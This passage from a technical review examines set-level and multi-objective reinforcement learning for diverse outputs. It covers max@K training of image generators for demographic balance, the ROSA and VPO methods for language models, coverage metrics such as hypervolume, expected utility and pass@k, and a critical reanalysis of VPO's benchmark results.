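Image generators have a similar problem, because repeated samples for one prompt often look alike. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) score each image on every category that a set should contain, then add up the set's best scores in each category. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) classes this as ReMax with a reward drawn uniformly from the criteria. Each draw therefore puts all the weight on one component.

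In the running example, A would win half of these draws, B the other half and C none. Drawing from the corners therefore suits mutually exclusive categories, where a compromise has no value. For example, someone who wants one red picture and one blue picture has no use for a picture that is faintly both.

Onoda and colleagues generate 16 images per prompt but score them in smaller sets, usually with as many images as there are categories. Each image's credit is the average amount it improves the score across many such sets, minus a baseline from the other images. Because the set size doesn't depend on the number of images generated, generating more can reduce the noise without making credit rarer. An image that repeats a common category can also receive negative credit, which never happens under ROSA's basic rule.

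A test with seven colour scores used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each image's scores add up to one, so no image can do well on all of them. Averaged over the colours, the best score among 12 images was 0.236 before training, 0.227 after GRPO with each image scored alone, and 0.370 with multi-axis max@K.

The main experiment concerned the perceived race of people in generated images. The model trained on 1,080 neutral descriptions of a person and then produced 16 images for each of 200 occupations. If $p_d$ is the share of images in category d and D is the number of categories, the Fairness Score is

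$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d |p_d - 1/D|}{2(1-1/D)}.$$

The measure is 1 when the categories are equally common and 0 when every image falls into one category. Training used the CLIP classifier, and two other automatic classifiers provided a check. The trained methods' scores are averages over three runs.

| Method | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
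| GRPO, each image scored alone | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| GRPO with higher rewards for rarer categories | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Multi-axis max@K | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

Measures of image quality stayed at or slightly above their original level. With ten combinations of perceived race and gender, the FairFace score rose from 0.530 to 0.746. On a second image model, FLUX.1-dev, it rose from 0.387 to 0.581 for race alone.

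Balance within each prompt improved much less. All five categories appeared among the 16 images for only 19 percent of occupations, compared with 9 percent originally and 86 percent for a perfectly even generator. If every occupation had the trained model's overall shares, the figure would be about 65 percent. Much of the overall balance must therefore come from different occupations leaning towards different groups. The 19 percent figure is more relevant to someone who wants varied images of one occupation.

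The set size also affected how well the gains carried over to other classifiers. As the set grew from 1 to 5, all three scores rose steeply. From 5 to 13, the CLIP score rose from 0.664 to 0.703, but the other two fell slightly, which is a mild sign of over-optimising the training reward.

Training on two perceived genders illustrated the averaging identity. The two scores of each image add up to one, so GRPO gave every image an advantage of zero and the model did not change. Multi-axis max@K failed in a different way on FLUX.1-dev, where gender balance on occupation prompts stayed at about 0.70. The neutral training prompts produced 91 percent women, while the occupation prompts produced 65 percent men, so the training corrected the opposite skew from the one in the occupation prompts. Training on other occupations raised the score to 0.795. The method also can't create categories that the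 generator never produces.

### Separate samples or one output

ROSA and VPO can share an objective, but they produce answers and assign credit differently. In the running example, three answers in one output can score 0.79, while three independent samples reach at most 0.741 and eight reach 0.785. Independent sampling needs more samples because some can be duplicates.

GX-Chen and colleagues accept that seeing earlier answers may help, but note that researchers disagree about whether current language models benefit from it. They also list three restrictions of a single output, which independent samples avoid: the prompt must state the number of answers and their format, the model must follow that format reliably, and large sets make for very long outputs.

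ROSA assigns credit better than VPO. In a group of A, C and C, ROSA gives all the credit to A, whereas VPO also reinforces both copies of C. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe crediting each answer individually, for example by the weightings it wins, as a natural extension of VPO.

ROSA's rule would need some care when one output contains several answers. An early answer influences the later ones, and removing it from the finished set and rescoring the rest does not measure that influence. Independent samples avoid this problem because no answer affects another.

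ROSA also avoids the distortion that Gao and colleagues found when GRPO subtracts the group mean from set-based rewards, because the value ROSA subtracts is calculated without the answer being scored. ROSA's MATH experiment with four length ranges used no further normalisation.

Neither research team compared ROSA and VPO on the same task, so the choice depends mostly on how the finished system will work. Independent samples suit a system that already draws dozens of answers in parallel. Putting the answers in one output makes more sense when there is room for only a few and a duplicate would waste a slot. Both methods have a drawback for a user who sees only one answer. In the running example, the best ROSA policy for three samples averages 0.60 at equal weights on one attempt, while a policy that always writes C scores 0.70.

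## Measuring coverage

A coverage measure turns a set of reward vectors into a single number. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that lists more than fifty. Most combine how close the solutions come to the true Pareto front, how they spread along it and how many there are, so two measures can rank the same pair of sets differently. In the running example, the set of A, B and C includes a best program for every weighting, yet the most popular measure can rank the set of C and D above it.

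### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the size of the region between a reference point and the solutions. With a reference point of (0, 0), each program covers a rectangle as wide as its share of large inputs and as high as its share of edge cases. C covers 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A and B add nothing because each of their rectangles has a side of length zero, so the three together also score 0.49. D adds a strip 0.1 wide and 0.3 high, which brings the total to 0.52.

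| Reference point | C | C, D | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| (−1, −1) | 2.89 | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| (−100, −100) | 10,140.49 | 10,150.52 | 10,200.49 | 10,200.52 |

Moving the reference point by only 0.1 puts A, B and C ahead of C and D. Changing the units can reverse the order again. If the rewards are percentages instead of shares and the reference point stays at (−1, −1), C and D lead by 5,351 to 5,101.

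A distant reference point makes the differences hard to see. At (−100, −100), a program that fails all forty tests scores 10,000, about 98 percent of the score of the full set. *PRISM* (2026) uses −100 for every objective in every environment, which may suit tasks with returns in the hundreds but would be a poor choice for shares of tests passed. Shah and Jeewa used (0, −50) for Deep Sea Treasure and (−1, −1, −1) for Four-Room. Hypervolumes are comparable only when they share the same task, units and reference point.

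The main argument for hypervolume is that a set that dominates another has the larger hypervolume. Tu and colleagues note that this is guaranteed only for solutions that beat the reference point. A and B each tie with the reference point (0, 0) on one component, so adding them to C leaves the hypervolume in the first row unchanged.

Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user values. D's extra 0.03 has no value to a user who applies weighted sums. In their reservoir example, one training step nearly doubled the expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30 percent. The objection is sound, but those percentages support it only weakly, because the percentage change in a hypervolume depends on the reference point.

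### Expected utility and the R2 indicator

Expected utility is the average score a user gets by picking the best member of a set for a randomly drawn weighting. With weighted sums, it has the same formula as VPO's set reward R(S). Under uniform weights, the set of A, B and C therefore scores 0.79, with or without D, while the set of C and D scores 0.71. This order is correct for users who apply weighted sums, and calculating it requires no reference point. The result depends on the distribution of weightings, which should resemble the users' actual preferences.

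Expected utility belongs to a family that Tu and colleagues call R2 utilities. Each is the average, over random scoring functions, of the best score in the set. The original R2 indicator used Chebyshev functions and reported the shortfall from a reference set. With weighted sums and no reference set, the R2 utility is the expected utility above. Hypervolume also belongs to the family because it can be written as such an average using Golovin and Zhang's random directions.

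Tu and colleagues prove that adding a solution never lowers an R2 utility, and that all R2 utilities have the diminishing returns that greedy selection relies on. They also explain that these utilities use the maximum score rather than the sum because a sum would favour many poor solutions over a few good ones.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that VPO's training objective is itself the R2 indicator with weighted sums. A high expected utility is therefore partly a result of training on the measure, and it shows that the optimisation worked, not that the coverage is useful. A fairer test uses a score that the method did not train on. On MuSiQue, with eight outputs per prompt during training, VPO's best of three beat GRPO's by 0.026 averaged over random weightings (0.856 against 0.830) and by 0.038 under the target weighting. VPO's lead was no larger on its own training objective, although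 each figure comes from a single run.

In practice, researchers average over a finite list of weightings. *R2 v2* (2024) points out that with eleven weightings, at most eleven solutions can count towards the score, however many the set contains. An even grid can also distort the average. With p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, A, B and C score 0.81 instead of 0.79, because the grid gives the two extremes too much weight. A few hundred random draws or a finer grid largely avoids both problems.

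### Scoring the policy that actually runs

Expected utility assumes that someone picks the best member of the set, but a weight-conditioned policy makes the choice itself and may choose badly. Suppose a policy has learned A, B and C but responds to its weights in reverse, producing A when p is below 0.3 and B when p is above 0.7. The set still has an expected utility of 0.79, but the policy achieves only 0.37.

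*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by dropping the maximum:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{\text{run}} = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[w \cdot J(w)\big],$$

where J(w) is the average return of the policy when it receives w. *C-MORL* (2024) likewise scores conditioned policies on what they do under each weighting in a fixed evaluation list. Both versions go by the name "expected utility", so a paper should state which one it uses. Reporting both is better still, because the gap between them is the utility that users lose when the policy picks the wrong behaviour.

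De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that even a policy that ignores its weights can do well on the usual measures. This can happen, for example, when the evaluator builds the set from individual episodes. A policy that writes A, B or C at random, whatever its weights, soon produces all three and gets the full 0.79, although its actual expected utility is 0.57. Averaging many episodes at each weighting before building the set removes this error.

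De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose adding a rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. They suggest Kendall's coefficient if the return should simply rise with the weight, and Spearman's if the two should also be roughly proportional. In a sweep of eleven weights, a perfect policy for the four programs has a Spearman correlation of 0.93, because long runs of equal results keep it below 1, and the backwards policy has −0.93. The correlation is undefined for a policy that always writes C, because its results never vary.

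A rank correlation does not measure the size of the response. A policy whose share of large inputs rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 over the sweep can have a correlation of 1. Evaluators should therefore report the correlation together with the span that Karouzos and Aletras use.

### Sparsity

Sparsity measures the gaps between solutions. The usual formula sorts the values of each objective separately, squares the gaps between neighbouring values, adds up the squares over all objectives and divides by the number of solutions minus one. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better, because small gaps let a user choose more finely between trade-offs.

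For A, B and C, the sorted values of each component are 0, 0.7 and 1. The squared gaps are 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58, so the sparsity is (0.58 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.58. Adding D lowers it to 0.29. Removing A and B lowers it further, to 0.17, so the set of C and D has the best sparsity of the three even though it contains neither specialist.

Sparsity can also improve when the programs get worse. If A, B and C each passed half as many tests, their sparsity would fall from 0.58 to 0.145. A front that has collapsed to one solution has no gaps. *LEMUR* (2026) warns that such a front can get a low value that looks favourable, and leaves the entry blank for a method that returned a single policy.

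Papers also disagree about how to define sparsity and what it means. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the distances between neighbouring solutions without squaring them, which gives 0.76 for A, B and C. Shah and Jeewa interpret high sparsity as a sign of both more diverse solutions and gaps in the front. Sparsity is useful for comparing the spacing of two sets that have similar hypervolume or expected utility and reach equally far at the extremes, but it should not be used alone to rank methods.

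### The worst weighting

An average over weightings can hide a group of users whom the set serves badly. Maximum utility loss finds the weighting where a set S falls furthest short of a reference set S*:

$$\mathrm{MUL}(S) = \max_{w}\Big(\max_{y \in S^*} w \cdot r(y) - \max_{y \in S} w \cdot r(y)\Big).$$

The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} have almost equal averages, 0.750 and 0.745, but their largest losses differ. The largest loss for {A, B} is 0.2, at p = 0.5, where C would be the best choice. For {A, C} it is 0.3, at p = 0, where B would be best. With two objectives and weighted sums, the largest loss always occurs at one of the two extreme weightings or at a weighting where members of the set tie, so only these need to be checked.

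The additive ε-indicator needs no weights. It is the smallest ε such that, for every solution on the true front, some member of the set is at most ε worse on every component. For A, B and C it is 0.1, because C handles 0.1 fewer large inputs than D. Hayes and colleagues prefer this measure to hypervolume because it bounds the utility a user can lose. With weights that sum to 1, the loss is at most ε. The bound can be loose. For A and B alone, ε is 0.7, but the largest actual loss is 0.2.

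Both measures need the true front, which is rarely known outside small benchmarks. Researchers usually substitute the best solutions found by any of the methods in the comparison. A method can then have a loss of zero because every other method missed the same solutions it did.

### Scoring a pool of candidates

A language model produces a fresh pool of answers for every prompt, so its measures score each pool separately and then average over prompts. The most common one, best@k, is the expected score of the best of k candidates. Drawing k candidates once would give a noisy estimate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead draw N = 30 candidates and calculate the average over all possible subsets of size k. Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the scores from highest to lowest. Candidate i is the best one drawn if the other k − 1 all come from the N − i candidates below it. Writing $q_i$ for the chance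 of this,

$$q_i = \binom{N-i}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \text{best@}k = q_1 s_1 + q_2 s_2 + \dots + q_N s_N.$$ For a pool of A, B, C and D at equal weights, best@2 is

$$\tfrac{3}{6}(0.70) + \tfrac{2}{6}(0.55) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.50) = 0.617.$$

When k equals N, there is only one subset, so best@30 from a pool of 30 is the pool's highest score and varies more by chance.

If every score is 0 or 1, the same formula gives pass@k. With c correct candidates in the pool, it simplifies to

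$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

On programming tasks, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test, so three correct programs among 30 give a pass@10 of 0.72. Best@k instead gives credit for the share of tests that the best of the k programs passes. If every program in a pool passes half the tests, best@k is 0.5 and pass@k is zero. Pass@k is therefore the more useful measure for someone who needs a working program, while best@k also shows progress on problems that no candidate solves yet. Both measures score the best of the k candidates, so they overstate the results of a system that has to choose one without running the tests.

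When a model writes several answers in one output, an evaluator can draw subsets as whole outputs or as individual answers pooled across outputs. Suppose each of ten outputs contains A, B and C. One whole output scores 0.79 averaged over random weightings, but three answers drawn at random from the pool of 30 score only 0.74, because they often include duplicates. This choice can change how methods rank. In the maze task, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared VPO with Max@k, which trains single answers for their best-of-k score under a fixed reward. Max@k led by 0.526 to 0.512 at k = 3 when individual answers were drawn from the pool, but VPO led from k = 2 onwards when whole outputs were drawn. Drawing whole outputs is closer to how a model that writes several answers at once would be used.

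Averaging best@k over random weightings gives the expected utility of the pool. Unlike the version for policies, this metric scores individual answers before averaging, so the average reward vector of a mixture of A and C does not count towards the score.

### Diversity without competence

The mean distance between reward vectors, which showed how little variety Random-w kept, doesn't measure quality. The pairwise distances between A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.33. Replacing C, a good compromise, with a program that fails every test leaves all three distances unchanged.

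The same problem appears in the MuSiQue results.

| Model | Mean distance | best@30 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for several answers | 0.855 | 0.506 |
| Multi-answer training under a fixed reward | 0.814 | 0.633 |
| VPO | 0.587 | 0.832 |
| Max@k | 0.175 | 0.802 |
| GRPO | 0.054 | 0.728 |

Multi-answer training under a fixed reward produced a much more varied pool of answers than VPO, but its best score was much lower. GRPO also had a higher best score, although its answers had almost no variety. The diversity calculation treats unreadable answers as vectors of zeros, so formatting errors can raise the measured diversity of a pool whose other answers are good.

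Counting candidates that are both distinct and competent is more informative. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treat two candidates as distinct if their reward vectors differ, and a candidate as competent if it scores at least half the maximum under the target weighting w*. The untrained model in this comparison wrote one answer per sample.

| Average per pool of 30 | Untrained | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
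| Distinct candidates | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Distinct and competent candidates | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| best@30 | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.832 |

The untrained model had the most distinct candidates, but many scored zero on every component. GRPO nearly eliminated the variety but improved the candidates that remained. VPO kept most of the variety, and almost three quarters of its distinct candidates were competent.

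The threshold of one half is arbitrary and can exclude specialists. On a four-step MuSiQue question, a perfect final answer with no correct citations scores 3/7 and fails the test, while four correct citations with a wrong answer score 4/7 and pass. The definition of "distinct" also has problems. Two phrasings of the same answer can count separately because the answer score gives partial credit for matching words. Two programs that use different algorithms but pass the same tests count as one, although a search that revises programs might benefit from having both.

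### Benchmarks and repeated runs

*A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023) presents the standard tools for agents in games and simulated robots. MO-Gymnasium has more than 20 environments with vector rewards, and supplies the true Pareto front where it is known. Each environment has a version number so that later changes don't affect comparisons without users noticing. The companion library, MORL-Baselines, has more than ten algorithms and calculates the main coverage measures.

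Felten and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times per environment and reported means with 95 percent confidence intervals. They suggest setting the reference point to a pessimistic estimate of the return on each objective, such as the lowest possible reward per step divided by 1 − γ. On a simulated running robot, PGMORL and CAPQL had better sparsity, while GPI-LS and GPI-PD had better hypervolume and expected utility, so which pair ranked higher depended on the measure.

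Hayes and colleagues recommend running the finished policies again before comparing them or offering them to users. Many algorithms estimate their policies' returns during training, and these estimates can be noisy or systematically too high. Choosing policies by these estimates and then reporting the same estimates makes the error worse, because policies with overestimated returns are more likely to be chosen.

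### Which measures to use

Expected utility should be the main measure when users choose their own trade-offs. A conditioned policy should be scored on what it does under each weighting, with the span and rank correlation for each objective used to check that the policy responds to the weights. Hypervolume is worth adding when users may have non-linear preferences, provided the paper states the reference point and units.

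When the model supplies candidates for a later search, the main measure should be pass@k or best@k under the target weighting, with k equal to the number of candidates the system will draw. The value at k = 1 shows how much performance the model loses on a single attempt. The number of distinct competent candidates helps to explain a good or bad result but cannot replace pass@k or best@k. If the search revises its candidates, the only way to tell whether the variety helps is to run that search.

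When the goal is resistance to a wrong reward, the maximum utility loss over the plausible weightings is more relevant than the average, because the concern is that the designer got the weighting badly wrong. But maximum loss can reveal only mistakes in the weights. If a test is faulty or all the reward models share a bias, every weighted sum of the components may contain the same error. In that case, the evaluation also needs a score from outside training, such as hidden tests or human ratings, for both the whole pool and the candidate that the system would choose.

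## Results on reasoning, tool-use and coding tasks

The VPO experiments by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues are the main test of coverage training in language models. The experiments score every model under a fixed target weighting w*, so random reward weights help here only if they improve the best candidate under w*.

### The tasks and the competing methods

Four of the five main tasks are small enough to compare several methods.

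- Maze has four reward components: reaching the exit, the share of gold collected, the share of diamonds collected and the share of lava tiles avoided. Qwen3-4B trained on it, and the test set has 100 mazes.
- MuSiQue gives the model a question and 20 paragraphs. Four components check whether it cites the right paragraphs, and the fifth measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, with 300 test questions.
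- EUREQA has one pass-or-fail component for each of five hidden entities. The model was Qwen3-8B, with 682 test questions.
- ToolRL scores the output format, the choice of tools, the argument names and the argument values. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, with only 80 test prompts.

On EUREQA, 156 of the test questions have the same chain of entities as a training question, though the wording usually differs. This overlap could raise every method's score.

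GRPO and Max@k both train single answers on w*, but Max@k rewards each answer for its contribution to the expected best score in a random group of four. MaxRL divides by the group's mean score instead of the standard deviation that GRPO uses, which gives rare successes more influence. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 7 under MaxRL and about 2.5 under GRPO. The fourth competitor, multi-answer training by Puri and colleagues, has the model write three answers in one output, as VPO does, but adds up their scores under w*.

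### Scores under the target weighting

| Task | GRPO best@3 | Max@k best@3 | VPO best@3 | GRPO best@30 | Max@k best@30 | VPO best@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.432 | 0.526 | 0.512 | 0.432 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.212 | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

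(On Maze, Max@k scored 0.568 with ten candidates and was still behind VPO with 30, which gives the range in the table.)

With three candidates, Max@k beats VPO on every task except EUREQA, and even GRPO beats VPO on ToolRL. With 30 candidates, VPO leads on MuSiQue, Maze and EUREQA and trails Max@k by 0.002 on ToolRL, while MaxRL does no better than Max@k on any task.

On MuSiQue, much of VPO's gain is in the final answer rather than the citations, and the answer is mostly what users of a question-answering system want. The best of 30 candidate answers had an average word-overlap score of 0.678 for VPO, 0.573 for Max@k and 0.447 for GRPO.

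On each task, at least one method without random weights achieves 70 percent or more of VPO's gain over GRPO at 30 candidates, so that gain does not show how much the random weights contribute. Max@k reaches this level on MuSiQue, Maze and ToolRL. On EUREQA, Max@k gains almost nothing, but multi-answer training reaches it with a score of 0.267. The case for VPO is that it comes first or nearly first on all four tasks, while each competitor does badly on at least one. Multi-answer training, for example, scored only 0.633 on MuSiQue and 0.436 on Maze.

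An obvious experiment is missing, one that keeps VPO's three-answer outputs but scores each output by its best answer under w* alone. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use the multi-answer baseline to argue that a fixed weighting gives the model no incentive to specialise. But that baseline also sums the answers' scores, whereas VPO takes the highest, and the baseline may have failed because a sum can favour slightly flawed copies of a perfect answer. The random-weights baseline, Random-w, can't replace the missing experiment either, because it scores each answer separately.

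### One training run per method

Each number in the table comes from a single training run. The researchers averaged the EUREQA and ToolRL results over four evaluation seeds, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from training.

Some later experiments retrained the same methods on MuSiQue, which gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. GRPO's best@30 was 0.728 in the main experiment and 0.767 in a later one. VPO's was 0.832, 0.860 and 0.847 in three experiments. Scores for one method can therefore differ by 0.03 or 0.04 between runs.

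VPO still beats GRPO on MuSiQue in this comparison, since its lowest score is 0.065 above GRPO's highest. On EUREQA, the lowest VPO score from two runs (0.279) is also above the highest GRPO score (0.251) at the same sampling temperature. VPO leads Max@k by 0.030 on MuSiQue, which is about as large as the differences between runs, and by at most 0.025 on Maze, which has only 100 test mazes. Determining whether VPO or Max@k is better on those two tasks would take several more runs of each.

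### The untrained model on Maze

With 30 samples, the untrained model scored 0.714 on Maze, above every trained method.

| Candidates | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one route per sample | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.596 | 0.714 |
| Untrained, three routes per output | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.334 |
| GRPO | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| VPO | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

VPO does better than the untrained model when only three or five routes can be checked. The two are about equal at ten routes, and the untrained model does better at 30. Checking a route takes only a simple simulation, so 30 is a reasonable number here.

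VPO gained almost nothing between 10 and 30 candidates, even though its reward vectors were still far apart, with a mean distance of 1.006 compared with 0.905 for the untrained model. The likely reason is that each output contains different routes, but much the same routes recur from one output to the next. VPO rewards variety within an output but has no term for variety between outputs, so a search that draws ten outputs may gain little over one that draws three or four.

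The comparison is a little unfair to VPO, because the untrained model does much worse when it has to write three routes at once. VPO raised best@30 from 0.334 to 0.593 in that format, while GRPO lowered it from 0.714 to 0.432 in its own. But the format doesn't matter to a user who wants a good route, and the untrained model's 0.714 in GRPO's format is higher than VPO's 0.593. This weakens the claim that coverage training is the best way to supply a search with candidates, at least when the untrained model already finds good routes by chance.

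*ReAPO* (2026) introduces a training method in which the model tries again after a wrong response. The method had a higher pass@32 than GRPO on all seven benchmarks at two model sizes. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base had a higher pass@32 than either trained model. Each question has four options, so scattered guesses will often include the right one.

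Untrained models did not match trained models on the other three VPO tasks, with a best@30 of at most 0.506 on MuSiQue, 0.153 on EUREQA and 0.123 on ToolRL. On these tasks, the model first had to learn to produce good answers at all. Evaluations of training for coverage should still include the untrained model, with the same number of candidates and its most natural prompt.

### More rollouts for the baselines

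VPO's grader scores 24 answers per prompt, three times as many as GRPO's. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether this explains the gain by giving GRPO, GDPO and Random-w 24 outputs per prompt on MuSiQue. Including GDPO also tests whether badly scaled reward components limited GRPO's performance.

| Method | Outputs per prompt | best@3 under w* |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 0.741 |
| GDPO | 8 | 0.737 |
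| GRPO | 24 | 0.763 |
| GDPO | 24 | 0.765 |
| Random-w | 24 | 0.755 |
| VPO | 8 | 0.779 |

Normalisation made little difference, but tripling the outputs closed more than half of the gap between GRPO and VPO. The remaining gap of 0.016 is small compared with the differences between training runs, so the ablation is weaker evidence for VPO than the statement that the baselines "don't match VPO" suggests.

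The comparison also favours the baselines because they generated 24 separate outputs, each with its own reasoning, while VPO's three answers can share theirs. The three runs with 24 outputs took about 100 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 11 for GDPO with eight outputs. VPO therefore reached at least the same score with much less generation.

The test also used only three candidates, and in the main experiment VPO's advantage was much smaller with three than with 30. GRPO with 24 outputs might still level off early, as it did with eight. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do not report best@30 for these runs, and they did not give the extra outputs to Max@k, the stronger competitor.

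### Higher sampling temperatures

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the model's next-token probabilities, so its samples vary more without retraining. This might be an easy remedy if GRPO's only problem were that its samples are too alike. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this remedy with new GRPO and VPO runs on two tasks.

| Task and method | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
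| MuSiQue, GRPO | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| MuSiQue, VPO | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.865 |
| EUREQA, GRPO | 0.251 | 0.262 | 0.270 | 0.273 |
| EUREQA, VPO | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.287 |

The columns are temperatures and the scores are best@30. On MuSiQue, the higher temperature raised both methods' scores by about 0.02, but even the best GRPO score was 0.059 below the worst VPO score. So temperature doesn't explain VPO's advantage there.

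Sampling temperature might explain a good part of the gap between VPO and GRPO on EUREQA. Raising it shrank the gap from 0.034 to 0.014, which is less than the standard deviation of VPO's score at that temperature (0.018). GRPO was still improving slightly at 1.5, the highest temperature tested. Someone who already has a GRPO model may want to try a higher temperature before paying for another training run.

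### Single attempts

The MuSiQue temperature runs also show that VPO scored lower than GRPO when only one answer was used. At a temperature of 0.7, the average score of a single candidate was 0.735 for GRPO and 0.663 for VPO. GRPO and Max@k also beat VPO on Maze with one candidate. In the main ToolRL results, VPO needed more than three candidates to beat GRPO, and at five candidates it scored 0.934 against GRPO's 0.923.

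However, writing several answers doesn't always make the first one worse. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. The first program from their multi-answer model was correct 49 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the model trained to give a single answer. That baseline looks weak, though, because the untrained model got 34 percent when asked for several programs. On questions with missing information, the two trained models tied at 19 percent.

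### Competitive programming

The fifth task uses a larger training set and is closer to how people use search with language models. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,269 programming problems, once with GRPO and once with VPO. Each test was a separate reward component, and w* was the share of tests passed. They evaluated both models on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that lists each problem's release date. All 279 are newer than the LiveCodeBench problems in the training set, though some may have been in the base model's original training data.

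GRPO had the higher pass@1, but VPO overtook GRPO as the number of candidates grew towards 30. VPO also had the higher best@k, and its lead grew with k.

This is encouraging because the task isn't built around a conflict between objectives. But the experiment compares only two methods, with one run each, and doesn't include Max@k. It is stronger evidence for training on sets of programs for a later search than for randomising the weights, because weights drawn uniformly over dozens of tests are often close to equal.

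Comparing the methods at equal numbers of candidates may understate VPO's efficiency at inference. Each output was limited to 4,096 tokens, so GRPO's 30 programs could take up to 122,880 tokens per problem, while VPO wrote its 30 in ten outputs, which could take at most 40,960. These figures are limits, not measured lengths, but a comparison at equal numbers of generated tokens would probably favour VPO more.

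### Evolutionary search on 32 hard problems

Best@k only selects from a finished pool of candidates, so the researchers also tested both models in a search that builds on earlier candidates. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program that repeatedly prompts a language model to improve earlier programs. In each of 200 iterations, the model wrote three new programs, for a total of about 600 per model on each problem. VPO wrote the three in one output, while GRPO wrote them as independent samples. OpenEvolve ran the programs on the problem's tests, and later iterations could use the results.

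They chose the problems in three steps:

1. They drew 30 new programs from each model for all 279 problems.
2. They ranked the problems by how many of the 60 programs passed every test, broke ties by the most tests that any program passed, and kept the 50 hardest. Neither model had fully solved any of these.
3. They reported the 32 problems on which both models' searches finished all 200 iterations.

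The GRPO model stopped improving early in the search, while the VPO model kept finding new solutions throughout and solved problems that neither had solved by plain sampling. This is the most direct evidence that a search can turn varied partial successes into a complete solution.

But VPO was already ahead on these 32 problems in the ordinary evaluation, with a mean best@30 of 0.44 against 0.26 for GRPO. Both models could pass some of the tests, and VPO could pass considerably more. According to the main text of the VPO paper, both models score zero at best@30 on these problems, but the figures above, which come from its appendix, contradict that.

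A search that starts from better programs should finish with better ones, even if variety doesn't help. The head start doesn't easily explain why GRPO stopped improving so early, so variety probably did help. Starting both models from the same set of programs would be a cleaner test. The 18 unfinished problems are another weakness, because the two models might have compared differently on them. The search also used the same tests that decided whether a problem counted as solved, so solve rates could be lower when the final tests are hidden.

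### Other evidence since May 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the VPO benchmarks between the paper's release in May 2026 and early December. The paper tested only models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models lose as much variety under GRPO or gain as much from VPO. *LEMUR*, which learns several rewards from preference feedback, cites VPO as motivation but leaves training for diversity in a later search to future work.

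The closest related experiments give mixed support. Onoda and colleagues ran each method three times on their image models. Their FairFace balance score had a standard deviation of 0.013, far smaller than its gain of 0.25 over GRPO, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Set-level rewards can therefore reliably produce coverage, but coverage was itself the goal in this experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues found that ROSA's varied solution lengths in mathematics did not improve overall pass@k, so that kind of variety evidently gave the model no new ways to reach a correct answer.

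*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant to programming. In it, a model writes code that describes digital circuits, which engineers judge on power, performance and area. The model sees earlier circuits for the same task and tries to add a better one. It learned to copy circuits it had already written when the reward depended only on whether the circuit passed its tests, or on that plus a single combined score for the three objectives. Training with these two rewards led to the lowest diversity and, in later iterations, the lowest win rates with both base models.

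Rewarding each circuit for the hypervolume it added to the existing set worked better, since a copy adds none. This result, from a task with real trade-offs, supports VPO's central idea of rewarding an answer for what it contributes to a set. However, the reward uses no random weights, and the researchers tested it with only three objectives. They expect the hypervolume calculation, which they repeat for every sampled circuit, to become a problem with more objectives.

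## When distinct specialists appear and how failure shows

With 16 candidates, VPO's gain over GRPO ranged from 0.161 on Maze to slightly below zero on UltraFeedback. Whether specialists appear and are worth having depends on six conditions, most of which an engineer can check before training.

### Six conditions

1. The components disagree about which answer is best. If one answer is best on every component, a set needs only that answer. To check, find the best answer to each prompt under each component alone and see whether the winners differ.

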